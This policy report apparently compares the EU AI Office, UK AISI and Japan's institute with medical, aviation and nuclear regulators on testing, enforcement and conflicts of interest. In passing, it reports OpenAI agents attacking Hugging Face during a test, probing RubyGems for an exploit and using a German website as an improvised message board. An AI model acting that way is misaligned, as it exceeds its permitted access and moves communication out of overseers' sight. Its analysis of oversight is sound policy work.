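Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly American companies that used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. AISI had evaluated it before the launch, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, but no EU body had access to it. Neither AISI nor the AI Office could compel developers at that point, so the comparison seems to be weak evidence for the voluntary approach. The Act's duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for almost another four months.

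The EU had to negotiate for access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, in late May, and the two sides then argued for months about what type of access ENISA would get and how much. One difficulty was how much of Europe's own systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model. Anthropic also told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, and the White House restricted foreign access for a time. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

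By then the Commission had held its enforcement powers for 39 days. The prospect of a demand under Article 92 may have helped to end the argument, but the easing of American restrictions explains the timing at least as well. The Commission credited "constructive engagement". ENISA, a cyber security agency, also has a different job from the AI Office. It examines a model to protect networks, while the AI Office checks whether the developer obeyed the law and, unlike ENISA, has powers under Article 92.

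Mythos 5.1 is a slightly better test of the EU's legal powers, because Anthropic finished it after they took effect. ENISA didn't get the model, and at first neither did AISI. The powers therefore made no visible difference when the US government wanted new models kept in the country. OpenAI had given the EU its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, before anyone could compel it to. By September ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra as well, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The same law applied to both companies, so their own choices and the US government's probably explain the difference between them better than the law does.

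All this suggests that passing a law isn't enough. It's still unclear whether the power would work if the Commission used it, because as far as outsiders know, the Commission hasn't formally demanded a model. An EU official admitted to AFP that trouble over access could arise again.

### Do companies tell a regulator less?

Sceptics predict the opposite, that companies will share less with a body that can fine them. Under the decision rule, a company that faces a fine for refusing will answer the Office's requests but may volunteer little else.

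OpenAI's incident reports fit that pattern. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack but did not send a formal report on an earlier episode, in May 2026, when its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers made the episode public in September and said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The company had also not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

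The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A cautious lawyer would probably advise any company to report no more than the Act requires, since an unnecessary report could start an investigation.

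But the case doesn't establish that fear of a fine kept OpenAI quiet. That explanation would be stronger if OpenAI had told AISI or CAISI about RubyGems while keeping it from Brussels, but there is no public evidence that it did. The company may have thought the episode trivial, or not known about it.

Some evidence, though, suggests that companies will keep cooperating with a body that can fine them. The Commission says its rules have already forced companies to hand over information, although Regnier declined to give AFP any details. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the October questions and had models under test at ENISA after the powers began. Companies that were going to stop cooperating with Europe as soon as it could fine them would probably have done so by then. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as "very cooperative", so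 both sides also had time to get used to each other before fines were possible.

The quality of the answers is harder to judge. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, a company could answer fully and on time while giving the Office very little information.

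### What joining the two jobs gains and costs

The great advantage of combining testing with enforcement is that the testers don't have to pass their findings to a separate regulator. If the Office's testers found that a model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, the Commission could demand a fix and fine the company for ignoring it. AISI would have to persuade the company, either directly or through a minister. The Office can also use what it learns from testing to set requirements, as it began to do when it sent companies guidance on external evaluation.

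The disadvantage is that a test which may lead to a fine has to meet a court's standards. The Office has to explain the test's purpose in advance, record exactly what it did and hear the company's side. AISI's testers can follow whatever looks promising. A regulator's testers can do that too, but its lawyers will want the test repeated before they rely on the result. The regulator is also limited in what it can publish while a case is open, because it has to protect confidential material and avoid appearing to have already reached a verdict.

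Enforcement is slow as well. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and the Commission asked detailed questions in October, received replies in late November and may open proceedings in January. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week. Establishing whether a company broke the law is a bigger task than testing one model, so the Commission was bound to take longer. But leading developers release several models a year, so a model could easily be out of use by the time the Commission reaches a decision about it.

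### Who checks the Commission?

The Commission proposes Europe's AI laws, runs programmes to build up the European AI industry, tests the models, decides whether a company has broken the rules and sets the fine. A company might reasonably fear that officials who have spent months on an investigation will want to find a violation. Benifei supports strong enforcement but still wants "operational independence" for the AI Office.

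The usual defence is that the Commission doesn't have the last word. Before it fines a model provider, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond (Article 101). Article 94 adds procedural rights from EU product law, under which an authority must state the exact grounds for a decision, tell the company how to challenge it and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. The EU's courts can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in a 2011 case about Menarini, an Italian drug company fined by a competition authority. It held that an administrative body may impose heavy penalties so long as a court can review them in full.

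These safeguards work, at least in competition cases, where the Commission has been both investigator and judge for decades. It fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but the EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024, so Intel had to wait 15 years for the case to end. An AI company would worry more about a restriction on its model than about a fine, because an appeal doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's decision and the model could be obsolete before the court ruled.

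Judicial review protects companies from an overly harsh Commission much better than it protects the public from an overly timid one, and there are signs that the Commission might be too timid. The official who spoke to AFP admitted that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission also wants American support for a global agreement on AI, so fining OpenAI could weaken its position in that unrelated negotiation. If the Commission quietly drops a case for such reasons, the company won't sue, and members of the public rarely can.

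The scientific panel is a partial remedy because its alerts let experts outside the Commission formally record a danger. But under Article 90, the Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to. The Commission could promise to publish each alert, after removing anything dangerous, along with its reasons for acting or not.

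## Could a product regulator, such as a medical-device body, do the job?

The EU's AI Office supervises the makers of AI models, but most regulators supervise finished products. Of these, medical-device regulators have more experience with AI than almost any others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Its British counterpart is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), an executive agency of the health department. Unlike AISI and CAISI, both can take a dangerous product off the market.

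### How an eye-screening tool reached American clinics

Device regulation starts with the intended purpose, which is the maker's statement of what a product does, which patients it is for and who will use it. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, reads photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* calls it the first autonomous AI diagnostic system, meaning it gives a result without a doctor reading the image. Its maker said it was for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and named the camera that clinics had to use.

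The purpose then determines the risk class. American devices run from class I (tongue depressors) to class III (pacemakers). The maker of a class II device usually follows the 510(k) route, by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the maker must prove that the device itself is safe and effective. IDx-DR had no equivalent on the market, so its maker used a third route, De Novo, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA put IDx-DR in class II.

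For evidence, the company tested the tool on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. Since then the company has had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and to go back to the FDA before making a significant change to the tool.

The British route has much the same steps, but the MHRA doesn't do most of the checking. Private organisations called approved bodies, which the manufacturers pay, assess the higher-risk devices. Makers of most Class I devices, the lowest class, themselves declare that their devices meet the rules. Many AI products have entered the market that way, so regulators have a limited understanding of their risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations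 for shared responsibility*.

### The same steps on a frontier model

A frontier model fails the first test for device regulation because it has no single intended purpose. The same model writes software, drafts letters and explains virology. If its maker doesn't claim a medical use, a device regulator has nothing to examine. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, McCarty wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (2026) that generative AI had largely escaped FDA oversight until then.

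Without a purpose for the model, the regulator can't set a risk class either. It could classify models by what they can do, but it would have to test them first. The FDA knew before it saw any data that the eye tool's main danger was a missed case of disease, whereas a frontier tester often learns what the danger is from the test.

The evidence step is harder still. IDx-DR takes one kind of picture and gives one of a few answers, which specialists can check against their own reading of the same eye. The FDA accepts that for generative AI devices the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A trial on 900 typical patients measures typical performance, which is the right measure for an eye clinic. An AI safety body also needs to know what a determined attacker could extract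 from a chatbot. A trial on 900 typical users would reveal almost nothing about that, because they would probably never ask how to make anthrax.

Device regulators mostly weigh risks and benefits to the same person, the patient, but the worst risks from a frontier model fall on people who have never used it. Those risks can also arise before any sale, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An American company does need permission before it tries a high-risk device on patients, and a legislature could require similar permission for a risky training run. But the device rule applies to studies with human subjects, and a developer testing an agent in an environment it believes is sealed doesn't think it has any.

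These problems lie in device law, and a legislature could give the same regulator a different law. Congress did that with tobacco in 2009. The FDA could hardly certify cigarettes as safe and effective, so Congress wrote a different test for new tobacco products, based on the health of the whole population, including people who don't smoke. It also funded a separate tobacco centre through industry fees. The FDA could host a frontier AI centre on similar terms. The centre would draw on the FDA's staff, habits and reputation, but use very little of its device rulebook.

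### Britain's AI Airlock

The MHRA has spent more than two years finding out where its rules don't work for AI. Its AI Airlock, which opened in April 2024, is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies and regulators test products and rules together. The MHRA says that taking part does not count as approval. The pilot included Philips Healthcare, AutoMedica, OncoFlow and Newton's Tree. According to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the pilot examined how to reduce errors in large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and how to monitor products after sale.

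The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase, which ended in March 2026, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Only three were tested in several environments. Experts discussed the other four in simulation workshops.

| Product | What it does | How the Airlock examined it |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Listens to consultations and writes notes | Several environments |
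| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises a patient's records at discharge | Several environments |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Reads tissue slides for cancer | Several environments |
| Octopath | Reads tissue slides for cancer | Simulation only |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Talk to and monitor people trying to lose weight | Simulation only |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | Simulation only |
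| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | Simulation only |

The most useful result for frontier models came from TORTUS, a tool meant only to write up consultations. It went beyond that purpose in about 39% of real consultation notes without active guardrails, and in 20% with them. Such a tool can start to influence the diagnosis without being redesigned. If a product with a narrow purpose exceeds it that often, a stated purpose is a weak way to control the general model underneath.

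The company also tried two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then on real consultations. A filter that removes invented content worked in both. A guardrail against attempts to manipulate the system worked well in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in practice, because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate it. This result is hard to reconcile with the fall from 39% to 20%, though the two results may concern different controls. The Airlock's experts concluded that manufacturers risk preparing for attacks that rarely happen while missing ordinary variation. That is good advice for a medical regulator, but a frontier tester needs nearly the opposite because it is looking for the rare user who does attack.

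Each feature of Numan's weight-loss assistant looked harmless alone. But participants in the Numan workshop thought that once the product combined a memory of the patient, clinician-reviewed test results and personal advice, it was closer to a medical device than a wellness app. A regulator that reviews each new feature separately could miss that shift.

The MHRA is still working out whether it regulates some common products. About 40% of British GPs use AI scribes, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Under recent MHRA guidance, summarised by HTN, the agency doesn't regulate some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review.

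In September 2026, a commission set up by the MHRA a year earlier proposed a new system for regulating medical AI, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. Its main idea is that a new model would start work under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation by performing well. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The commission also wanted continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers. For products with many uses, it proposed regulating only the medical functions, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, though Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the law has not changed yet. These are sensible plans for medical AI, but they wouldn't give the MHRA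 any reason to check whether a general model would help someone with weapons.

### What the FDA has authorised, and what it is considering

The FDA has authorised at least one device built around a large language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the agency cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, on 23 December 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* dates the application to 29 September, so the review took less than three months. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company announced the clearance six months later and describes the app as the first of its kind to use patient-facing language models.

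UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but a fixed algorithm calculates their insulin doses under a plan set by their own doctor. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. This design suits a device regulator because the dosing is predictable even though the language model isn't. UpDoc's clearance is therefore little evidence of how the FDA would judge a model that chose the dose itself.

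The FDA has been considering that harder problem since November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on generative AI. The committee returned to the subject a year later. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position on some software that supports doctors' decisions. A researcher told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that two of the uses the agency described reverse its 2022 guidance.

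In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes assessing these devices roughly the way doctors are assessed. The maker would first run the finished product through benchmarks for ten kinds of competence, including recognising an emergency, refusing to be led outside its scope and checking with a human before an irreversible action. The maker would then confirm the results with clinical evidence, which could range from old patient records to a full trial. The FDA would ask for more evidence from products that act more independently or could do more damage when wrong. The paper isn't guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

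In the same paper, the FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, thinks this would save companies money and give the FDA better evidence. That may well be right for medical devices, because a faulty insulin app would probably harm patients one at a time and the regulator could withdraw it after the first reports. The same trade would be reckless for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic, because the regulator might not learn of the danger until the epidemic had begun.

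The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the model underneath it. It suggests learning about the model through a voluntary master file, in which a developer such as OpenAI would confidentially describe the model's architecture, training data, known failures and guardrails, and promise to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". So even an agency that can ban the product expects to rely on the developer's goodwill to learn about the model, much as AISI does.

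### What a device regulator would bring

The strongest argument for putting the body in a product regulator is that such regulators are used to refusing approval. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its American distributor supplied better safety data. The company pressed her repeatedly, and by the time it gave up, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. AISI has never had to withstand that kind of pressure over a release, because it has no power to block one.

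Device regulators also run systems for learning from accidents. Manufacturers have to report serious incidents, and in Britain clinicians and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Similar reporting would be useful for AI agents, whose developers have so far largely decided for themselves what to disclose. But many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, and the current rules assume that a fault shows up as a distinct event. An AI product can get worse so gradually that nobody has an incident to report.

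A device regulator would struggle to hire people who can break a frontier model. The MHRA would need an exception to normal pay rules, as AISI has, and might find it awkward to pay an AI specialist far more than the doctor who decides whether a heart valve is safe. Testers in an established regulator would also still be exposed to politics. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed some of the FDA's device reviewers, then asked many of them back within days.

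A more basic problem is that each regulator specialises in one sector. A frontier tester needs to understand both pathogens and how hackers break into a power grid. The MHRA knows about patients, trials and hospitals but has no particular knowledge of attacks on power grids, and the energy regulator would need to bring in expertise on pathogens. The MHRA also has 44 recommendations to carry out, so a frontier unit inside it would compete for attention with work that is more obviously the agency's job.

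### The Boeing 737 MAX

A product regulator that can't hire enough experts can easily rely on the manufacturer's instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had done this for decades when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Under Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 of them had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

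The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, set further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could set it off. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA engineers working on the certification didn't know. The FAA also let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that made this decision.

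Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. China and the EU grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much and that some Boeing employees with FAA duties had failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with those duties, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve each employee who does this work and made it illegal to interfere with them.

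The case does not prove that delegation always fails, since American aviation became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating, and Boeing's engineers did know the aircraft best. The FAA also had the power to ground the MAX, and once it did, it kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months. It failed because it could no longer tell when the manufacturer was wrong.

The same could easily happen with AI, where developers know far more about their models than any regulator. Medicine already shows signs of it. British manufacturers pay the approved bodies that assess them, and the Airlock's case studies record each company's investigation of its own product. A health bill before Parliament could reduce the reliance on approved bodies by letting the MHRA assess and license devices itself, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). But the agency would then need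 the experts it can't easily hire.

### Lending testers to other regulators

Britain could avoid that problem by keeping its testers in one place and lending them out. Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot, built on a leading general model, that advises patients on their medicines. The MHRA would ask AISI what it already knew about that model, such as how easily users could get around its safeguards. AISI's staff would help design the tests and perhaps run the most technical ones. The MHRA would add its medical knowledge and decide whether to allow the product. When the developer updated the model, AISI would repeat the tests and tell the MHRA if the results changed.

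A central tester serving all the regulators would make much better use of scarce people. If ten regulators each hired ten specialists, they would need 100, about the size of AISI's whole technical team. A central tester could also keep a private set of benchmarks for all of them. The FDA wants the people who mark the answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, and a public tester would meet that condition.

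British cyber security already works this way. Sector regulators, not the National Cyber Security Centre, enforce the rules for essential services such as water and energy. The Centre wrote the framework that many of these regulators use to assess companies, and it gives them technical advice.

No country has a well-documented arrangement of this kind for frontier AI. Australia comes closest on paper, since its institute's job includes advising regulators. The UK's AISI has no clear public record of testing a product for a regulator. The Airlock would have been an obvious place to start, but AISI is not among the bodies MHRA lists on the Airlock's expert committee and governance board. Those bodies include the data protection regulator, the care regulator and what was then AISI's parent department.

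Testing a medical chatbot for a regulator would take AISI's time away from the next frontier model, so the regulators would have to pay for the work or AISI would need more staff. Developers may also share less with AISI if regulators use their test results in licensing decisions.

Lending would also not cover the most serious risks. With AISI's help, the MHRA could refuse a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice. If AISI found that the underlying model could help someone grow a pathogen, the MHRA could keep it out of medical products, but it could not stop the developer from releasing it to everyone else.

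## What if its parent also promotes AI adoption?

Some AI testing bodies sit inside organisations that also have to promote AI use, whereas a medical-device regulator isn't supposed to care whether doctors buy more devices. Since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AISI as well as for Britain's AI strategy and for spreading AI through the public sector. Japan's institute sits in an agency that promotes information technology.

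If ministers judge officials by how much AI people use, the officials have a reason to soften reports of test results that would slow adoption, or to hold them back until after a launch. They can also keep the testing team short of money and staff, so that it finds fewer problems. None of this requires dishonesty. An official who believes AI will shorten hospital queues may think a warning is exaggerated, and may ask for another round of checks that nobody would have wanted if the news had been good.

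### The case for keeping them together

The usual reply is that people are more likely to adopt AI if they trust it. Kanishka Narayan, then Minister for AI Opportunities, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that Britain would benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust, and that AISI was one of the building blocks of that trust (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He thought people were too quick to see a trade-off between adoption and safety, and was more interested in where the two overlap.

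Safety testing and promoting adoption overlap most obviously when the government is the customer. Suppose a department wants a chatbot that helps people claim benefits, and AISI knows that outsiders can easily hijack the underlying model. If AISI tells the buyers, they can refuse to sign until the developer fixes the problem. A large customer can insist on this without any regulatory power. A tester in the same building as the buyers is also more likely to hear about the contract in time to warn them.

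Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements for firms that check AI systems in critical infrastructure, while the UK's accreditation service certifies the firms that meet them. They don't want AISI to lead AI adoption in the public sector, because that would overstretch its technical staff. But they do want it to help British testing firms grow, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That would give AISI a promotional job of its own, which might make it reluctant to say that those firms' tests were poor.

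The argument from trust works best over the long run, and it assumes that hidden findings eventually come out. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that publishing a bad result would lower adoption by 10 percentage points, and that a scandal over hiding it would lower adoption by 40. A department that cared only about adoption would publish only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 25%. A minister who expected to be in another job by the time of the scandal would need a higher chance of exposure to publish.

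### Britain's agreements with the companies it tests

The British government has signed a memorandum with each of three developers whose models AISI tests. All three memoranda cover both the use of the company's AI and the company's cooperation on safety.

| Company | Published | Adoption and growth | Work with AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2025 | AI tools for public services; support for start-ups and universities | Continued research on capabilities and security risks |
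| OpenAI | July 2025 | Use of its models in government and business; possible role in AI infrastructure | Possible new programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Possible "Gemini for Government"; science tools for researchers | Priority access to frontier models; joint research |

None of the agreements is legally binding. The government announced the Anthropic agreement in the same press release as AISI's new name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology credited the agreement to the Sovereign AI unit, which exists to build up Britain's AI industry.

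The Google DeepMind agreement contains the most specific promises. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company offers to explore a version of Gemini for government departments and another based on England's national curriculum, and it promises AISI priority technical access to its frontier models. The agreement runs for 36 months, until December 2028, although DSIT, which signed it, no longer exists. On the day of its publication, Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum with AISI on safety research. Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025) describes this memorandum as part of the company's broader collaboration with the government. The two sides could have put the promise of access in a document unrelated to selling Gemini.

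The government already uses some of these companies' products. It chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its main website, GOV.UK. The assistant will start by helping people find work. Officials also use a tool called Consult, which sorts public responses to consultations using OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised the suspicion that officials who depend on a company's tools will favour it in policy decisions. It also pointed out that the OpenAI agreement leaves the government free to buy from Anthropic.

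The safeguards in the agreements are about procurement. Google DeepMind gets no advantage or disadvantage in future competitions for contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in those competitions. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) each have a shorter clause about future purchases. These clauses protect rival bidders, but they don't cover what happens if AISI finds a serious flaw in a product that the government is about to launch. The UK government fact sheet that announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office doesn't mention any safeguard for AISI's findings either.

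The move separated AISI from some of the promoters of AI adoption, perhaps by accident. The Government Digital Service, which is building the GOV.UK assistant with Anthropic's engineers, went to the culture department. But AISI's parent, the Cabinet Office, leads on AI adoption across the civil service, so it still has a stake in whether officials use these products.

So far the agreements don't seem to have kept AISI quiet. It published its unflattering comparison of OpenAI's models while OpenAI's memorandum was in place. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 AISI also published a letter saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. That was awkward for ministers who had been advertising AISI's access to models.

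The government's decision to publicise AISI's November warning also suggests that it cares about more than adoption, even though the Cabinet committee announced that day is also meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI", according to 10 Downing Street. But no department had to delay a launch because of the letter. The public record doesn't yet include a case in which AISI criticised a product that its own parent was about to introduce.

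There is also no public evidence that the agreements have helped much with access. Anthropic had both its memorandum and the GOV.UK work when it withheld Mythos 5.1. The White House's request evidently mattered more to the company than the British government's business.

### Japan's institute

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which belongs to the economy ministry. By July 2026 the IPA's English name had changed to the Innovation Platform Agency.

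The IPA shares control of the institute. A council led by Japan's Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses its projects (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Twelve ministries and five organisations take part, including some of the country's main research laboratories. This makes it harder for one agency that promotes AI to suppress a finding. But the Cabinet Office also coordinates policy under a 2025 law that promotes the development and use of AI, so the IPA and the Cabinet Office both oversee the institute while promoting AI. The institute does not appear to have a published rule that lets it release findings against their wishes.

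In much of its work, the Japan AI Safety Institute treats safety as a way to get more people to use AI. One project, from January 2026, is its *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). In another, a task force with companies including the telecoms group NTT is improving a free testing tool that the institute released in September 2025.

Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版） 概要* (2026) summarizes the findings of a task force that wants to avoid two kinds of failure. The first is unsafe AI that harms users and damages its developer's reputation. The second is safe AI that is so inconvenient that users leave and the business fails. The task force wants balanced tests that lead to AI that is both safe and widely used. That is sensible advice for a company deciding how cautious its customer-service chatbot should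 be, but a team measuring whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen shouldn't let the effect on sales influence its answer.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's other publications include guides to evaluation and an annual report on AI safety in Japan. It has also taken part in joint tests with foreign counterparts and lists reports from two of them, one on testing models in different languages and the other on testing agents. The agent exercise was mainly about how to run such tests rather than how the models scored.

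Unlike AISI, the Japanese institute does not appear to have published a pre-deployment evaluation of a named frontier model. Its host's role in promoting AI may be part of the reason, but Japan also has no developer as advanced as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the institute may have chosen to concentrate on methods. Singapore is a partial counterexample. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank CFG, lists Singapore's centre among the bodies that have to balance safety against innovation and adoption. Yet the country had already attacked a frontier model to find its flaws, so a promotional remit evidently doesn't prevent that kind of work.

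### The Atomic Energy Commission

Older industries have much longer records than AI. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it. The Commission licensed reactors, paid for research on them and wanted utilities to build more.

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study, WASH-740, which estimated that the worst accident at a reactor could kill 3,400 people. Reactors soon became much bigger, so in 1964 the Commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the figures. The new work suggested that as many as 45,000 people could die. Officials feared that such numbers would reduce public support for nuclear power, and the Commission did not publish them. It released the working papers in 1973, after critics threatened to sue for them under the Freedom of Information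 Act.

The division that developed new reactors also controlled the safety research budget, and its director prioritized a new type of reactor over safety work on the ones that utilities were already building. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the government's own laboratories revealed doubts about the emergency cooling systems in those reactors. The Commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from the division in 1973.

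Congress abolished the Commission the following year in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, declaring that separating licensing and regulation from the Commission's other work was in the public interest. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own research office, took over safety, and another agency took over development. Congress acted partly because of the conflict of interest and partly because the oil crisis had persuaded it that the country needed one agency for all kinds of energy research.

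After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy had survived the split and still influenced the new regulator, which had taken over many of the AEC's staff.

### The FAA and the Minerals Management Service

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar double duty from 1958, when Congress told its predecessor to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, an internal FAA memo had recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its licence to fly, but the agency let the airline keep flying.

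The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, partly blamed the FAA. After an earlier fire, the Board had asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in that type of cargo hold. The FAA had refused, largely because of the cost to airlines.

Transportation Secretary Federico Peña, who had publicly defended ValuJet's safety after the crash, asked Congress to end the FAA's double duty. Congress did so that October, in a section of the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act headed "Elimination of dual mandate". The law made safety the highest priority and deleted the word "promoting", but it changed less than the heading suggests, because the FAA kept a duty to encourage civil aeronautics. The legislators who settled the final text said they were addressing a public perception of conflict and didn't expect the FAA to reorganise.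 Two decades later the FAA still relied too heavily on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX, so the new wording evidently hadn't made the agency independent of the industry.

An Interior Secretary created the US Minerals Management Service by order in 1982. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and policed the safety of their rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began an oil spill that lasted 87 days. A month after the explosion, another Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency's break-up because its missions conflicted. Separate offices took over leasing, safety and revenue.

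President Obama's national commission on the spill reported in January 2011. It concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the agency, and that its safety staff had too little funding and training to keep up with drilling in deeper water. It also cited evidence that managers had changed or played down their own scientists' findings about environmental risks to approve drilling plans faster. In at least one office, staff could earn bonuses for meeting deadlines to approve leases or drilling. The commission thought Salazar's reforms didn't go far enough, and wanted a safety agency with more protection from politics and a head who served a fixed term.

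### How far the comparison carries

These agencies could stop a reactor, an airline or a rig, but AISI and the Japanese institute can't stop anything. A parent that promotes AI therefore has less reason to pressure them, because a developer can release its model whatever they find. The EU's AI Office is closer to the older agencies, since it enforces the law as well as encouraging the use of AI. Unlike the Minerals Management Service's parent, though, it doesn't depend on revenue from the companies it oversees.

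The three cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them for going wrong. American flying became much safer during the four decades when the FAA had to promote it. The cases show how a promotional duty can distort safety work, but not how often it does.

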